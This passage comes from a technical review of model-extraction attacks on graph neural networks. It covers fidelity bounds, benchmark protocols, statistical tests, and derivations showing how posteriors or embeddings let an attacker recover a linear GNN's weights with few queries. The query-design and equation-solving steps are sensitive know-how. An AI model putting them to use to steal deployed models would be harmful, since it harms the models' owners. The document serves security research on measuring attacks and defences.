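Neither $w$ nor $q$ can be negative, so fidelity is at least $a_T + a_S - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative). It reaches this minimum when the models never err on the same node. For the maximum, note that the models always disagree on a node that only one of them gets right. The share of such nodes is at least the difference between the accuracies, which gives

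$$a_T + a_S - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a_T - a_S|$$

Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the same limits in terms of error rates and disagreement.

In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments on Pubmed, a GraphSAGE surrogate learned from the embeddings of a GraphSAGE target. The target's accuracy was 0.909 and the surrogate's was 0.881. Given those accuracies, fidelity had to lie between 0.790 and 0.972, and the measured value was 0.941.

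If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.909 × 0.881 = 0.801 of the nodes and both wrong on 0.091 × 0.119 = 0.011. Pubmed has three classes, so if errors fall evenly on the two wrong ones, the models would choose the same wrong class for half of the nodes they both get wrong. Expected fidelity would then be about 0.806, far below 0.941.

The same figures also limit how many of the target's mistakes the surrogate could have repeated. The sum $w + q$ must equal 0.941 − 0.790 = 0.151. The shared errors $w$ cannot exceed the target's own error rate of 0.091, and $q$ cannot exceed $w$, so $q$ lies between 0.060 and 0.076. The surrogate gave the same wrong class on 66% to 83% of the nodes that the target misclassified. Agreement on the target's errors is the most direct evidence of a faithful copy, and papers could easily report it exactly.

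The limits can also reveal inconsistent figures. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks with very few queries. For Physics, a graph of co-authors, one of its tables lists a target accuracy of 96%, a surrogate accuracy of 90.0% and a fidelity of 84.1%. Two models with those accuracies must agree on at least 86% of nodes. The same surrogate accuracy and fidelity appear in the paper's test of a defence that flips 10% of the target's labels at random. The fidelity was therefore probably measured against the labels after flipping, while the 96% is the accuracy of the target without the defence. The choice of reference matters because even a perfect copy of the undefended target would match only about 90% of the labels after flipping.

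### Agreement without copying

Some nodes are hard for any model. Most GNNs will misclassify a paper on one topic that mostly cites papers on another, often into the same wrong class. The gap between 0.806 and 0.941 therefore doesn't prove that the surrogate learned the target's particular behaviour.

To measure this, Klabunde and Lemmerich trained 50 GCNs for each dataset on the same labelled nodes with the same settings. They varied only the random initial weights, though the graphics processors also added a little randomness. None of the models was trained on another's outputs. The table gives percentages for four of their seven datasets. The expected agreement assumes, as above, that errors are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong classes.

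| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected agreement | Measured agreement | Errors of one model that another repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 69.1 | 50 | 92.7 | 84.3 |
| Pubmed | 76.8 | 62 | 97.4 | 94.2 |
| Computers | 81.0 | 66 | 89.5 | 66.7 |
| Physics | 92.7 | 86 | 98.4 | 87.7 |

On Pubmed, two independently trained GCNs agreed on 97.4% of nodes, more than Shen and colleagues' surrogate and target did. The comparison favors the independent models because they shared an architecture and every training label, while an attacker usually has different nodes and may choose a different architecture. But it shows that the baseline for agreement can't be calculated as if independent models made unrelated errors.

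The right baseline for the surrogate's fidelity is the fidelity of a control model with the same architecture, trained on the attacker's own nodes, edges and true labels, without any of the target's outputs. Shen and colleagues' experiments lack this control. Subtracting the control's fidelity from the surrogate's gives the fidelity added by the queries.

Jagielski and colleagues did run such a control, on images. Their target had learned from a billion Instagram pictures, and the attacker held ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. A network trained on ImageNet's own labels reached a fidelity of 95.1%. The same network trained on the target's probabilities reached 96.2%. Across two architectures and two amounts of data, the target's answers added between 0.7 and 1.4 points. (These figures use a looser form of fidelity, based on the top five classes out of 1,000.)

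That gain may not be the same size on graphs, where none of these studies has measured it in a matched experiment. It also applies only to attackers who have labels. An attacker without labels can get class information only from the target's outputs, so comparison with a control trained on true labels would understate what they gained.

### Why accuracy and fidelity rise together

Shen and colleagues calculated the correlation between their surrogates' accuracy and fidelity for each of the three target architectures, and found values of 0.957, 0.988 and 0.959, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlations were slightly higher when the attacker had to estimate the edges. They concluded that an attacker who wants high fidelity, which is hard to check without more queries, can aim for accuracy instead.

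Much of this correlation is arithmetic. The two answer keys differ only on the nodes that the target gets wrong, so a surrogate's fidelity can never differ from its accuracy by more than the target's error rate:

$$|\text{fidelity} - a_S| \le 1 - a_T$$

Shen and colleagues' GraphSAGE targets had error rates of only 4% to 14%, depending on the dataset, so a surrogate's fidelity was close to its accuracy. The accuracies of the GraphSAGE surrogates ranged from 70% to 95%, partly because some surrogates came from the much weaker attacks on t-SNE points. With accuracy varying that widely, a high correlation between accuracy and fidelity was almost certain.

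Aiming for accuracy is sound advice while an attacker's surrogate is still poor, because a surrogate with 70% accuracy cannot be faithful to a target with 92%. Once the surrogate approaches the target's accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and fidelity is little help in judging whether it makes the same mistakes. In the Pubmed example, a surrogate with the same accuracy of 0.881 could have had a fidelity anywhere from 0.790 to 0.972.

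### Unusual inputs

A test set drawn from the same graph as the training data mostly contains ordinary nodes, on which competent models tend to agree. An attacker who uses the copy for reconnaissance often needs it to match the original on other inputs. To test how well extraction reproduces a model's behavior on such inputs, Jagielski and colleagues stole one image classifier ten times, with the same queries and answers but different random seeds. The copies agreed with each other 93.4% of the time on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples, and 60.2% on random noise.

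When two copies disagree on an input, at least one must differ from the target, so the random seed decided the answer. Even with the seeds fixed, leaving only hardware randomness, agreement on test images was 93.7%. High fidelity on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a copy is suitable for testing an attack that uses unusual inputs, such as a cluster of fake accounts.

The same gap affects owners who hide test inputs in their models to prove theft later. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the surrogates had a median fidelity of 84% on ordinary nodes but reproduced none of the target's responses to the hidden inputs.

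### Comparing posteriors and embeddings

Fidelity depends only on the top class, which makes it easy to interpret but crude. Node A's posterior of (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) and a surrogate's (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) count as full agreement, because both put class 1 first. The posteriors (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) are almost identical but count as disagreement.

KL divergence, which attackers use as a training loss, also works as a test measure if one averages it over nodes the attacker did not query. It is 0.056 for node A. It becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class that the target considers possible, so a few overconfident answers can dominate the average. Klabunde and Lemmerich use the mean absolute error instead, the average difference per class:

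$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |f(v)_c - g(v)_c|$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. For node A it is (0.05 + 0.13 + 0.08)/3 = 0.087, and for the nearly identical pair 0.007. Dividing by $C$ makes values from datasets with different numbers of classes hard to compare.

Models with closer posteriors do not always agree on the class more often. On Pubmed, Klabunde and Lemmerich's GATs had posteriors slightly closer to each other than their GCNs did (a mean absolute error of 0.0225 against 0.0249), but the GATs disagreed on the class of more nodes (3.75% against 2.57%).

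Embeddings are harder to compare, since two models can arrange nodes identically along different axes. If a surrogate swaps the two numbers in every embedding, so that A moves from (2, 1.5) to (1.5, 2), and its head swaps them back, all its predictions match the target's, but A's two embeddings are 0.71 apart. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes measures that avoid this problem. Centred kernel alignment computes how similar each pair of nodes is within each model, then compares the two sets of similarities on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling an embedding space leaves the score unchanged. A simpler measure lists each node's nearest neighbours in both spaces and divides the number of nodes on both lists by the number on at least one. If each list has ten neighbours and eight are on both, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

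Shen and colleagues compared the surrogate's embeddings with the target's by eye, in a t-SNE plot of 200 nodes. The surrogate separated the classes in the same regions as the target, but the plot doesn't measure how closely the two embedding spaces match.

### McNemar's test

Podhajski and colleagues' 2025 paper adds a statistical test as evidence of similarity. McNemar's test counts $b$, the nodes that only the target gets right, and $c$, the nodes that only the surrogate gets right. In its common form, the statistic is

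$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

The null hypothesis is that the two models have equal error rates. A small p-value means that a difference between $b$ and $c$ as large as the observed one would be unlikely if the error rates were equal. Podhajski and colleagues read a high p-value as a sign that the stolen model resembles the original.

The test cannot support that reading, because it compares how often the models err and ignores whether they err on the same nodes. Take a target that gets 90 of 100 nodes right, and two surrogates:

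| | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10, all on nodes the target gets right | The target's 10, with the same wrong classes, plus 6 more |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Fidelity | 80% | 94% |
| $b$ and $c$ | 10 and 10 | 6 and 0 |
| Exact p-value | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Surrogate 2 is a much better copy, but the test ranks surrogate 1 higher. Something similar happened in the paper's results on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science. The two-stage attack of Shen and colleagues had a fidelity of 81.0% and a p-value of 0.04. The new attack had a fidelity of 73.6% and a p-value of 0.09, so the test ranked the less faithful surrogate higher.

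Another problem is that the p-values come from only 70 test nodes. With so few, models with clearly different error rates can still get a high p-value, whereas ten times as many nodes would usually give the same two models a lower one. The paper's fidelity figures are better evidence for its attack than these p-values.

### A common protocol

Differences in set-up can change fidelity as much as differences between attacks do. Zhao and colleagues re-implemented twelve attacks for GraphIP-Bench and compared each result with the nearest setting in the attack's original paper. Seven differed by more than ten points. One attack by Wu and colleagues rose from 80.9% to 94.8% on Cora. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to their use of the same data splits, query budgets and model sizes for every attack.

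GraphIP-Bench divides each node-classification graph into four non-overlapping sets for training, validation, testing and querying. The default target is a small GCN with 16 hidden units, and further experiments use GAT and GraphSAGE.

| Part of the protocol | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Twelve: nine designed to use real graph data, three that generate their own queries |
| Defences | Twelve: four watermarks, one integrity check, and seven that alter answers or look for suspicious queries |
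| Graphs | Ten, with 2,708 to 169,343 nodes |
| Query budgets | 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the size of the test set |
| Attacker's data | Features and edges, features only, edges only, or neither |
| Repetition | Three random seeds, with the mean and standard deviation |
| Measures | Accuracy, macro F1, fidelity, running time and memory |

The graphs range in homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, from 29% to 93%. The benchmark tests attacks alone, defences alone, and every attack against every defended target. In the last case it measures fidelity to the defended model. Its list of measures does not include the fidelity of a matched control, so its results rank attacks under equal conditions but do not show how much of a copy's agreement with the target comes from the target's answers.

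Three seeds are enough when runs give similar results, but results varied widely on Computers, a graph of 13,752 computer products in ten classes. When the defence added a little noise to the answers, the targets' accuracy there averaged 44.0%, with a standard deviation of 21.1 points. The noise is probably not the main cause of the low accuracy, because targets averaged only 34.8% with a defence that returns just the top class, which cannot change which class comes top. The graph is not too hard for a GCN either, since Klabunde and Lemmerich's GCNs reached 81% on it, with a standard deviation of about one point.

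Fidelity to such unstable targets is very noisy. At the largest budget, one attack on undefended targets had a mean fidelity of 67.0% on Computers, with a standard deviation of 44.8 points. With three runs and a maximum of 100%, this is possible only if two runs had high fidelity and one had very low fidelity, so none was close to the mean. If a failed target puts nearly every node in one class, a surrogate that always predicts that class will have high fidelity but no practical value. This probably explains why the same attack, without any real graph data and at the smallest budget, had a mean fidelity of 82% but a macro F1 of 5%. Zhao and colleagues' main summary of attacks on watermarked models also uses Computers, so even differences of twenty points in it may be due to chance.

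## Which outputs reveal the most

An embedding contains more numbers than a posterior, and a posterior contains more than a hard label. The extra numbers don't necessarily help an attacker, because they may have little to do with the predictions the attacker wants to copy. For a GNN without nonlinear functions, simple algebra shows exactly how much each output helps the attacker.

### Solving a linear GNN

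Removing the ReLU from Kipf and Welling's two-layer GCN lets its two weight matrices merge into one, $W = W^{(0)}W^{(1)}$. With $K$ layers, and $S$ for the normalised edges, the class scores are

$$Z = S^K X W$$

The matrix $X$ has one row of $d$ features per node, and $W$ has one column of $d$ weights for each of the $C$ classes. The product $S^K X$ contains the features after $K$ rounds of mixing with neighbours, and it involves no learned weights. Node $v$'s row of this product, $\tilde{x}_v$, holds the node's smoothed features. The node's score for class $i$ is $\tilde{x}_v \cdot w_i$, where $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W$.

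Since the softmax preserves the gaps between scores, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is a difference of scores:

$$\ln \frac{p_{v,i}}{p_{v,C}} = \tilde{x}_v \cdot (w_i - w_C), \qquad i = 1, \dots, C-1$$

The attacker can compute the left side from the returned posterior, and $\tilde{x}_v$ from the query. Only the weight differences are unknown, so each posterior gives $C-1$ linear equations. Comparing other pairs of classes adds no information, because the resulting equations are differences of these $C-1$.

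The three-node example A–B–C is a linear GNN of this kind, with two features and three classes. After two rounds, A's smoothed features are (2, 1.5) and B's are (1.67, 2). Suppose the attacker queries both nodes and receives the posteriors (0.547, 0.331, 0.122) and (0.395, 0.551, 0.053). The log-ratio of class 1 to class 3 is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. Writing $(u_1, u_2)$ for $w_1 - w_3$ gives

$$2u_1 + 1.5u_2 = 1.5, \qquad 1.67u_1 + 2u_2 = 2$$

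The only solution is (0, 1). The same calculation for class 2 gives $w_2 - w_3 = (-1, 2)$. The attacker can set the weights of class 3 to zero, use (0, 1) for class 1 and (−1, 2) for class 2, and get the target's exact posterior for any node in any graph. The target's own weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), differ from the copy's by the same vector in every class, which does not affect the posterior.

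*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) introduced this kind of equation-solving for logistic regression and other models that return class probabilities. For the linear GNN, the attacker needs only one more step, smoothing the features before writing down the equations.

Pubmed has 500 features and three classes, which makes 1,000 unknown weight differences. Each posterior gives two equations, so 500 queries with linearly independent smoothed features determine all of them. If the model also has a bias term for each class, the attacker needs one more query.

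A hard label gives only inequalities. If the service returns "class 1" for A, the attacker learns that

$$\tilde{x}_A \cdot (w_1 - w_2) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{x}_A \cdot (w_1 - w_3) > 0$$

Labels rule out some weights but never leave a single solution. For example, multiplying all the weights by ten changes no label, though it pushes the posteriors much closer to 0 or 1. A label with three possible classes carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of information, so five hundred labels carry at most about 792 bits, less than one bit for each of the 1,000 weight differences.

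An attacker who can choose features freely can learn more from labels by running a binary search between two inputs with different labels. Each query halves the interval that contains the class boundary, so ten queries locate a boundary point to about a thousandth of the starting interval. A point on the boundary gives an equation in the weights instead of the inequality that a single label gives. At that precision, finding all the weight differences up to a common scale takes roughly 10,000 labels, compared with 500 posteriors.

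For embeddings, suppose the encoder is also linear and computes $S^K X E$, where $E$ has one column for each of the embedding's $b$ numbers. Each query then gives $b$ equations, one per column. Five hundred independent queries determine $E$ for any $b$, since each extra column adds as many equations as unknowns. With $b = 256$, the attacker recovers 128,000 encoder weights but none of the head's weights.

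| Output for one Pubmed node | What it gives the attacker | What 500 independent queries determine |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Two inequalities | A region of possible weights |
| Posterior | Two equations | All 1,000 weight differences, and so every posterior |
| Embedding of 256 numbers | 256 equations | All 128,000 encoder weights, but not the head |
| t-SNE point | No equation in the weights alone, since its position depends on the other points | Nothing exact |

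### Why attackers imitate nonlinear GNNs instead

This calculation works only if the attacker knows that the model is linear, how many layers it has and how it normalises the edges. To compute $\tilde{x}_v$, they also need every feature and edge within $K$ steps of each queried node. The service must also return posteriors at nearly full precision.

The queries must also be independent, and on a real graph they may not be. Two nodes with the same smoothed features give the same equations, and if a word appears in none of the queried neighbourhoods, its weights remain unknown. An attacker who can submit invented graphs avoids both problems by sending isolated nodes, each with a single feature set to 1. Such a node has no neighbours whose features could mix with its own, so its posterior directly gives the weight differences for that feature. Five hundred of these queries cover Pubmed, although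 the nodes would not resemble real papers.

According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, equation-solving attacks need a known architecture and between one and four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model. Attacking the linear GNN on Pubmed takes only half a query per weight difference, because each posterior gives two equations.

With a ReLU between the layers, the equations are no longer linear. They contain products of unknown weights from different layers, and a hidden unit contributes only when its input is positive, which depends on unknown weights too. There may also be too few equations. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, a GraphSAGE target on Pubmed with 256-wide embeddings has about 194,000 weights. If the service returns posteriors, the roughly 5,900 query nodes give about 11,800 equations, so very different weights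 could fit all the answers. Embeddings would give about 1.5 million equations, but the attacker would still have to solve a nonlinear system. GraphSAGE can also sample neighbours at random, in which case the attacker doesn't know exactly which nodes contributed to an answer.

GNN attackers therefore train a surrogate to imitate the outputs, which gives up exactness but does not require knowing the architecture.

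### When an embedding determines the posterior

If the head processes each node separately, the posterior is a fixed function of the embedding, so anyone who has the head can compute a node's posterior from its embedding. But different embeddings can produce the same posterior. With three classes, a linear head uses only two directions in a 256-dimensional embedding space, and moving an embedding in any of the other 254 leaves the posterior unchanged.

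A node's embedding no longer determines its posterior if the last layer also aggregates neighbours. Suppose the service for the three-node graph returns embeddings after the first round and treats the second round as part of the classifier. A's embedding is then (2, 1) whether C starts at (2, 4) or (8, 4), because C is two steps away. But A's posterior changes from (0.55, 0.33, 0.12) to (0.69, 0.15, 0.15). To predict this change, an attacker also needs B's embedding, which moves from (2, 2) to (4, 2), and the edge between A and B.

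In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a node's embedding determines its posterior for some target models but not others. Their GraphSAGE targets have two graph layers followed by a linear head, so the embedding determines the posterior. Their GIN and GAT targets have three graph layers, and the embedding comes from the second. The third layer combines information from neighbouring nodes again as it classifies. The surrogate's head processes one node at a time, so it cannot reproduce that step even if the surrogate's encoder is perfect.

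Posteriors from these GIN and GAT targets depend on nodes up to three steps away, while the surrogate's encoder has only two graph layers, so it is hard to predict which output should work better against GIN and GAT. Against GraphSAGE, embeddings should work better if the attacker can learn the encoder and train a good head.

### Fidelity by type of output

The table gives Shen and colleagues' fidelity results, in percent, for GraphSAGE surrogates that copy GraphSAGE targets.

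| Dataset | t-SNE point | Posterior | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 74.8 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Pubmed | 88.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Citeseer | 70.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Coauthor | 84.4 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| ACM | 93.6 | 93.2 | 94.1 |
| Amazon | 74.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 |
| Average | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.5 |

Stealing from embeddings gives the highest fidelity on five of the six datasets, but the lead over posteriors averages only 1.2 points. Fidelity is much lower with t-SNE projections, about 11 points below posteriors. It also varies more between runs, with a standard deviation on Amazon of 6.4 points over five runs, compared with 0.5 for embeddings.

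Posteriors do better in other combinations. When a GraphSAGE surrogate copied a GAT target on ACM, fidelity was 93.1% with posteriors and 88.8% with embeddings. Fidelity with t-SNE points was also higher than with embeddings, at 90.3%. The service computes these points from the embeddings, so they cannot contain more information. The attack must therefore have made poor use of the embeddings. A GIN surrogate copying GAT targets on the same dataset did slightly better with embeddings, reaching 93.0% fidelity, compared with 92.5% with posteriors.

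Some of the advantage of embeddings over posteriors may come from helping the surrogate learn more from the attacker's own labels. The largest advantage in these experiments came from GIN targets on Amazon, where a GraphSAGE surrogate's fidelity was 84.6% with embeddings and 77.8% with posteriors. Its accuracy with embeddings was 89.0%, higher than the target's 85.6%. The surrogate's encoder produces as many numbers as the service returns, so a head trained on true classes has at least 64 numbers to work with in the embedding attack but only eight in the posterior attack.

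### Matched and mismatched architectures

Averaging over the six datasets shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Each cell gives the mean fidelity with posteriors, then with embeddings.

| Target | GraphSAGE surrogate | GIN surrogate | GAT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 92.3 → 93.5 | 93.9 → 92.8 | 91.2 → 89.3 |
| GIN | 85.4 → 86.1 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 83.4 → 82.8 |
| GAT | 90.5 → 89.9 | 90.7 → 91.0 | 90.8 → 91.5 |

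An attacker who sees posteriors gains little by guessing the target's architecture correctly. GIN surrogates copied GraphSAGE targets slightly better than GraphSAGE surrogates did, and all three surrogates did about equally well against GAT. The attack's success depended more on the target's architecture than on the type of output. GIN targets were the hardest to copy from either posteriors or embeddings.

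Matching the target's architecture seems to help more with embeddings than with posteriors. Embeddings gave higher fidelity than posteriors in 12 of the 18 comparisons with matched architectures, but in only 15 of the 36 with different ones. A likely reason is that the loss trains the encoder to reproduce every number in the embedding, including those that barely affect the class. An encoder that aggregates neighbours differently from the target may spend much of its training on details it cannot reproduce well. A posterior, by contrast, contains only what the target uses to choose between classes.

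Podhajski and colleagues reran the comparison in 2024 with test nodes kept separate from those used for training and querying, and embeddings' advantage for matched architectures disappeared. For the same two-stage attack, embeddings had higher fidelity in only 7 of the 18 matched comparisons and 16 of the 36 mismatched ones. When GraphSAGE surrogates copied GraphSAGE targets, average fidelity was 93.0% with posteriors and 92.4% with embeddings. The overlap in the original test sets may have favoured embeddings, although the rerun also used smaller hidden layers.

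The rerun reproduced the problem on ACM. GraphSAGE surrogates again copied GAT targets much better from posteriors than from embeddings (93.4% against 85.5%), while GIN surrogates did about equally well with both. The gap therefore does not look like it was due to chance in one data split. This result is another reason not to treat a low score for embeddings as proof that they contain little information.

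Shen and colleagues also varied the models' width. They trained GAT targets with 64, 128 and 256 hidden units on Citeseer and copied each with GraphSAGE surrogates of the same three widths. The surrogate's width had only a limited effect on its accuracy, so an attacker need not know the target's width either. In their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found that a mismatch between target and surrogate architectures reduces fidelity but does not prevent extraction.

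### Hard labels against posteriors

Shen and colleagues did not test hard labels, but Zhao and colleagues' benchmark includes related attacks that use either posteriors or hard labels. The table shows mean fidelity and standard deviation on the Computers dataset, with real features and edges available.

| Attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Posteriors | 67.5 ± 12.4 | 55.8 ± 28.2 |
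| Hard labels | 43.9 ± 8.1 | 28.4 ± 20.5 |
| Hard labels, two surrogates | 72.9 ± 5.5 | 82.1 ± 2.8 |

The best results came from hard labels with a different training method, although posteriors did far better than hard labels in the two single-surrogate attacks. The targets on this graph were unstable, and the plain hard-label attack had the same mean and standard deviation at the largest budget and at a tenth of it, so something other than the number of answers was probably limiting it. These results are too noisy to measure how much posteriors help, but they show that an attack can work well without them.

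DeFazio and Ramesh's preliminary result, in which hard labels gave higher fidelity than posteriors, is also consistent with this. An attacker who receives posteriors can derive the hard labels from them and train on those alone, so the extra probabilities can reduce fidelity only if the attacker trains on them.

### A control with a random encoder

Podhajski and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a comparison that indicates how much the target's embeddings add to an attack. In one attack, they gave a GCN random weights, froze its encoder so that it learned nothing from the target, and trained only a head on the target's hard labels for 100 randomly chosen nodes. They also ran Shen and colleagues' two-stage attack with 100 random queries and access to the target's embeddings.

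The targets were five-layer GraphSAGE models with 512 hidden units, and every surrogate in this comparison was a five-layer GCN of the same width. The two-stage attack received 100 embeddings of 512 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers. The random-encoder attack received 100 labels, which carry at most 232 bits on a five-class graph such as Physics. Podhajski and colleagues also trained a GCN's encoder and head together on the hard labels. The table gives percentages.

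| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Fidelity: random encoder, hard labels | Fidelity: whole GCN trained on hard labels | Fidelity: two-stage attack with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8 | 77.0 | 47.0 | 77.0 |
| CS | 93.9 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Physics | 96.0 | 87.8 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Photo | 93.0 | 87.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 |
| WikiCS | 72.5 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 81.0 |

On average, the two-stage attack's fidelity was only 3.2 points higher than the random encoder's. On Reddit the two were equal, and on Photo the random encoder was ahead by less than its standard deviation of 1.8 points. On Physics, the whole GCN trained on labels came within half a point of the attack with embeddings. Embeddings gave a clear advantage over both label-only methods only on CS and WikiCS.

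The comparison has two weaknesses that could make embeddings look less useful than they are. First, the original two-stage attack trains its head on true classes. If the rerun did the same, its head learned to predict those classes, while the random encoder's head learned to predict the target's answers, which are what fidelity measures. Second, 100 embeddings are not many for training a five-layer encoder. With thousands of queries, the two-stage attack might increase its lead, since a random encoder never improves.

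On Photo, the choice of surrogate affected fidelity more than the embeddings did. When Podhajski and colleagues ran the two-stage attack with the surrogate architectures from the attack's original paper, fidelity was between 70.6% and 74.9%, compared with 86.3% for the five-layer GCN. The GraphSAGE surrogate had the lowest fidelity. It is the same type of network as the target but has fewer layers.

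### Why random encoders work

Most of what a trained GNN encoder does to the features does not depend on its weights. Each layer mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours, whether its weights are trained or random. On a homophilic graph, most neighbours share the node's class. Averaging the features of ten nodes from the same class reduces independent noise to about a third and brings nodes of that class closer together, even before training.

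Random weights also preserve much of the information in the smoothed features. In a linear GNN, a random encoder $R$ followed by a trained head $V$ computes

$$S^K X R V$$

If $R$ has at least as many columns as there are features, some $V$ almost certainly makes $RV$ equal to the target's $W$. Pubmed has 500 features, so a random encoder 512 wide would lose no information, and training only a head could match a linear target exactly. Physics has 8,415 features, so a 512-wide encoder must lose some information. A random matrix still tends to keep similar nodes close together and different ones apart, which may be enough for a classifier with five classes.

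Podhajski and colleagues connect this to the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a method for telling graphs apart. The test labels each node, then repeatedly replaces each label with a code for the node's label and its neighbours' labels. Nodes with different surroundings usually end up with different labels. A random GCN does something similar with vectors. It also gives similar vectors to nodes with similar surroundings, so the head can generalise from one node to another.

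They also collected evidence from earlier work on self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder without class labels. The figures are accuracies measured with a trained head.

| Dataset | Random encoder | Self-supervised encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| WikiCS | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| Photo | 92.0 | 93.1 |
| Computers | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Physics | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Pubmed | 69.6 | 76.8 |
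| Citeseer | 61.9 | 71.8 |
| Cora | 69.3 | 82.3 |

Training the encoder added 0.7 to 3.8 points on the first five graphs and 7 to 13 points on the three citation graphs, which Podhajski and colleagues class as transductive. They attribute the larger gains to transductive training, which can use the whole graph, including the edges of the test nodes, so the encoder learns representations that suit those nodes. The number of labels may matter too. The usual split of Cora has only 20 labels per class, and with so few examples it is harder to train a head to pick out the useful outputs of a random encoder.

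The argument from averaging is weaker for heterophilic graphs, where neighbours often belong to different classes. A layer that averages neighbours' features mixes the classes. An encoder would need trained weights to keep a node's own features distinct from its neighbours'. None of the comparisons here includes a random encoder on a strongly heterophilic graph.

### Where embeddings still help

The target's embeddings helped most clearly on WikiCS, though more for reconnaissance than for theft. They gave the surrogate an accuracy of 64.9%, only 1.9 points above the random encoder's 63.0%, but its fidelity was 9.6 points higher. Much of the additional agreement was therefore probably on nodes that the target misclassified.

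The accuracies and fidelities above show how large this effect could be. The target misclassified 27.5% of the nodes. The surrogate trained with embeddings must have given the same wrong class to between 59% and 79% of those nodes. For the random encoder, the range is 31% to 65%. The ranges overlap, but the embeddings very likely helped the surrogate learn errors specific to the target. On Reddit, CS, Physics and Photo, the target was right on at least 93% of nodes, so there were far fewer mistakes to copy.

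Embeddings alone were not enough to get this result. The contrastive attack of Podhajski and colleagues received the same kind of embeddings on WikiCS, but its fidelity was 70.0%, slightly lower than the random encoder's. Its contrastive loss does not require the surrogate to match the target's vectors exactly, so the surrogate may have missed the details that distinguish this target from any other good classifier.

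Embeddings are also more useful than posteriors to an attacker who wants the encoder itself, for instance to train heads for other tasks. A random encoder may be enough for one classification task, but it lacks what the owner's encoder learned from training data. Posteriors keep only the few directions in the embedding space that one head uses.

The combination of embeddings and posteriors is especially revealing when the head is linear and works on one node at a time. If $h_v$ is the embedding and $v_i$ are the head's weights for class $i$, then

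$$\ln \frac{p_{v,i}}{p_{v,C}} = h_v \cdot (v_i - v_C)$$

This equation has the same form as the one for the linear GNN, with the known embedding in place of the smoothed features. It holds however many nonlinear layers the encoder has. An attacker who gets both outputs can therefore recover the weight differences of a head on 256-wide embeddings from 256 independent queries, or 257 if there are bias terms. The attacker still has to imitate the encoder, but no longer needs labelled nodes to train a head.

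## Extraction without the real graph

The attackers in the previous sections mostly had the features and edges of a large share of the graph. Others would have less, since a social network may show friendships but hide profiles, and a bank shows neither. An attacker who lacks part of the graph has to fill it in before training a surrogate, and one who lacks all of it has to make up its own queries.

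### Seven kinds of partial knowledge

Wu and colleagues' seven attacks cover every combination of node features, edges and a labelled shadow graph that an attacker could have, except having none of them. The table gives each attack's fidelity in percent.

| Attack | What the attacker holds | How the attacker fills the gap | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Features of some nodes, edges around them | Makes up features for the neighbours | 89.6 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
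| 1 | Features of some nodes | Learns edges between them | 82.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| 2 | All edges | Uses each node's index as its features | 80.9 | 60.2 | 72.8 |
| 3 | Shadow graph | Trains on it and sends no queries | 79.0 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| 4 | Shadow graph, features, edges | Trains on both graphs side by side | 79.0 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| 5 | Shadow graph, features | Learns edges, then trains on both graphs | 80.7 | 72.7 | 81.8 |
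| 6 | Shadow graph, all edges | Combines the models from attacks 2 and 3 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 81.3 |

The 84% to 89% agreement in the paper's abstract comes from attack 0. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one small GCN on three citation graphs and an attacker who holds about a quarter of the nodes.

In attack 0, the attacker knows that the queried nodes have neighbours but not what those neighbours' features are. The attack estimates them from nearby nodes with known features:

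$$x'_v = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{u} \frac{x_u}{D_u} + \frac{1-\alpha}{m}\sum_{w} \frac{x_w}{D_w}$$

Here $u$ runs over the $n$ known neighbours of node $v$, $w$ runs over the $m$ known nodes two steps away, $D$ is a node's number of edges, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two groups. In the three-node example A–B–C, an attacker who knows A's features (4, 0) and C's (2, 4) would guess (3, 2) for B, whose real features are (0, 2). Even rough guesses for the features of immediate neighbours raised fidelity by 1.1 to 3.2 points, but guesses for nodes two steps away lowered it slightly.

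Attack 2 gives every node a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so the feature matrix $X$ becomes the identity matrix. The first layer of the GCN then computes $\hat{A}W^{(0)}$ instead of the usual $\hat{A}XW^{(0)}$. Each node has its own row of weights, which the layer averages with its neighbours' rows. The surrogate can therefore classify nodes in the known graph, but it has no row for a new node and learns nothing about how the target uses features.

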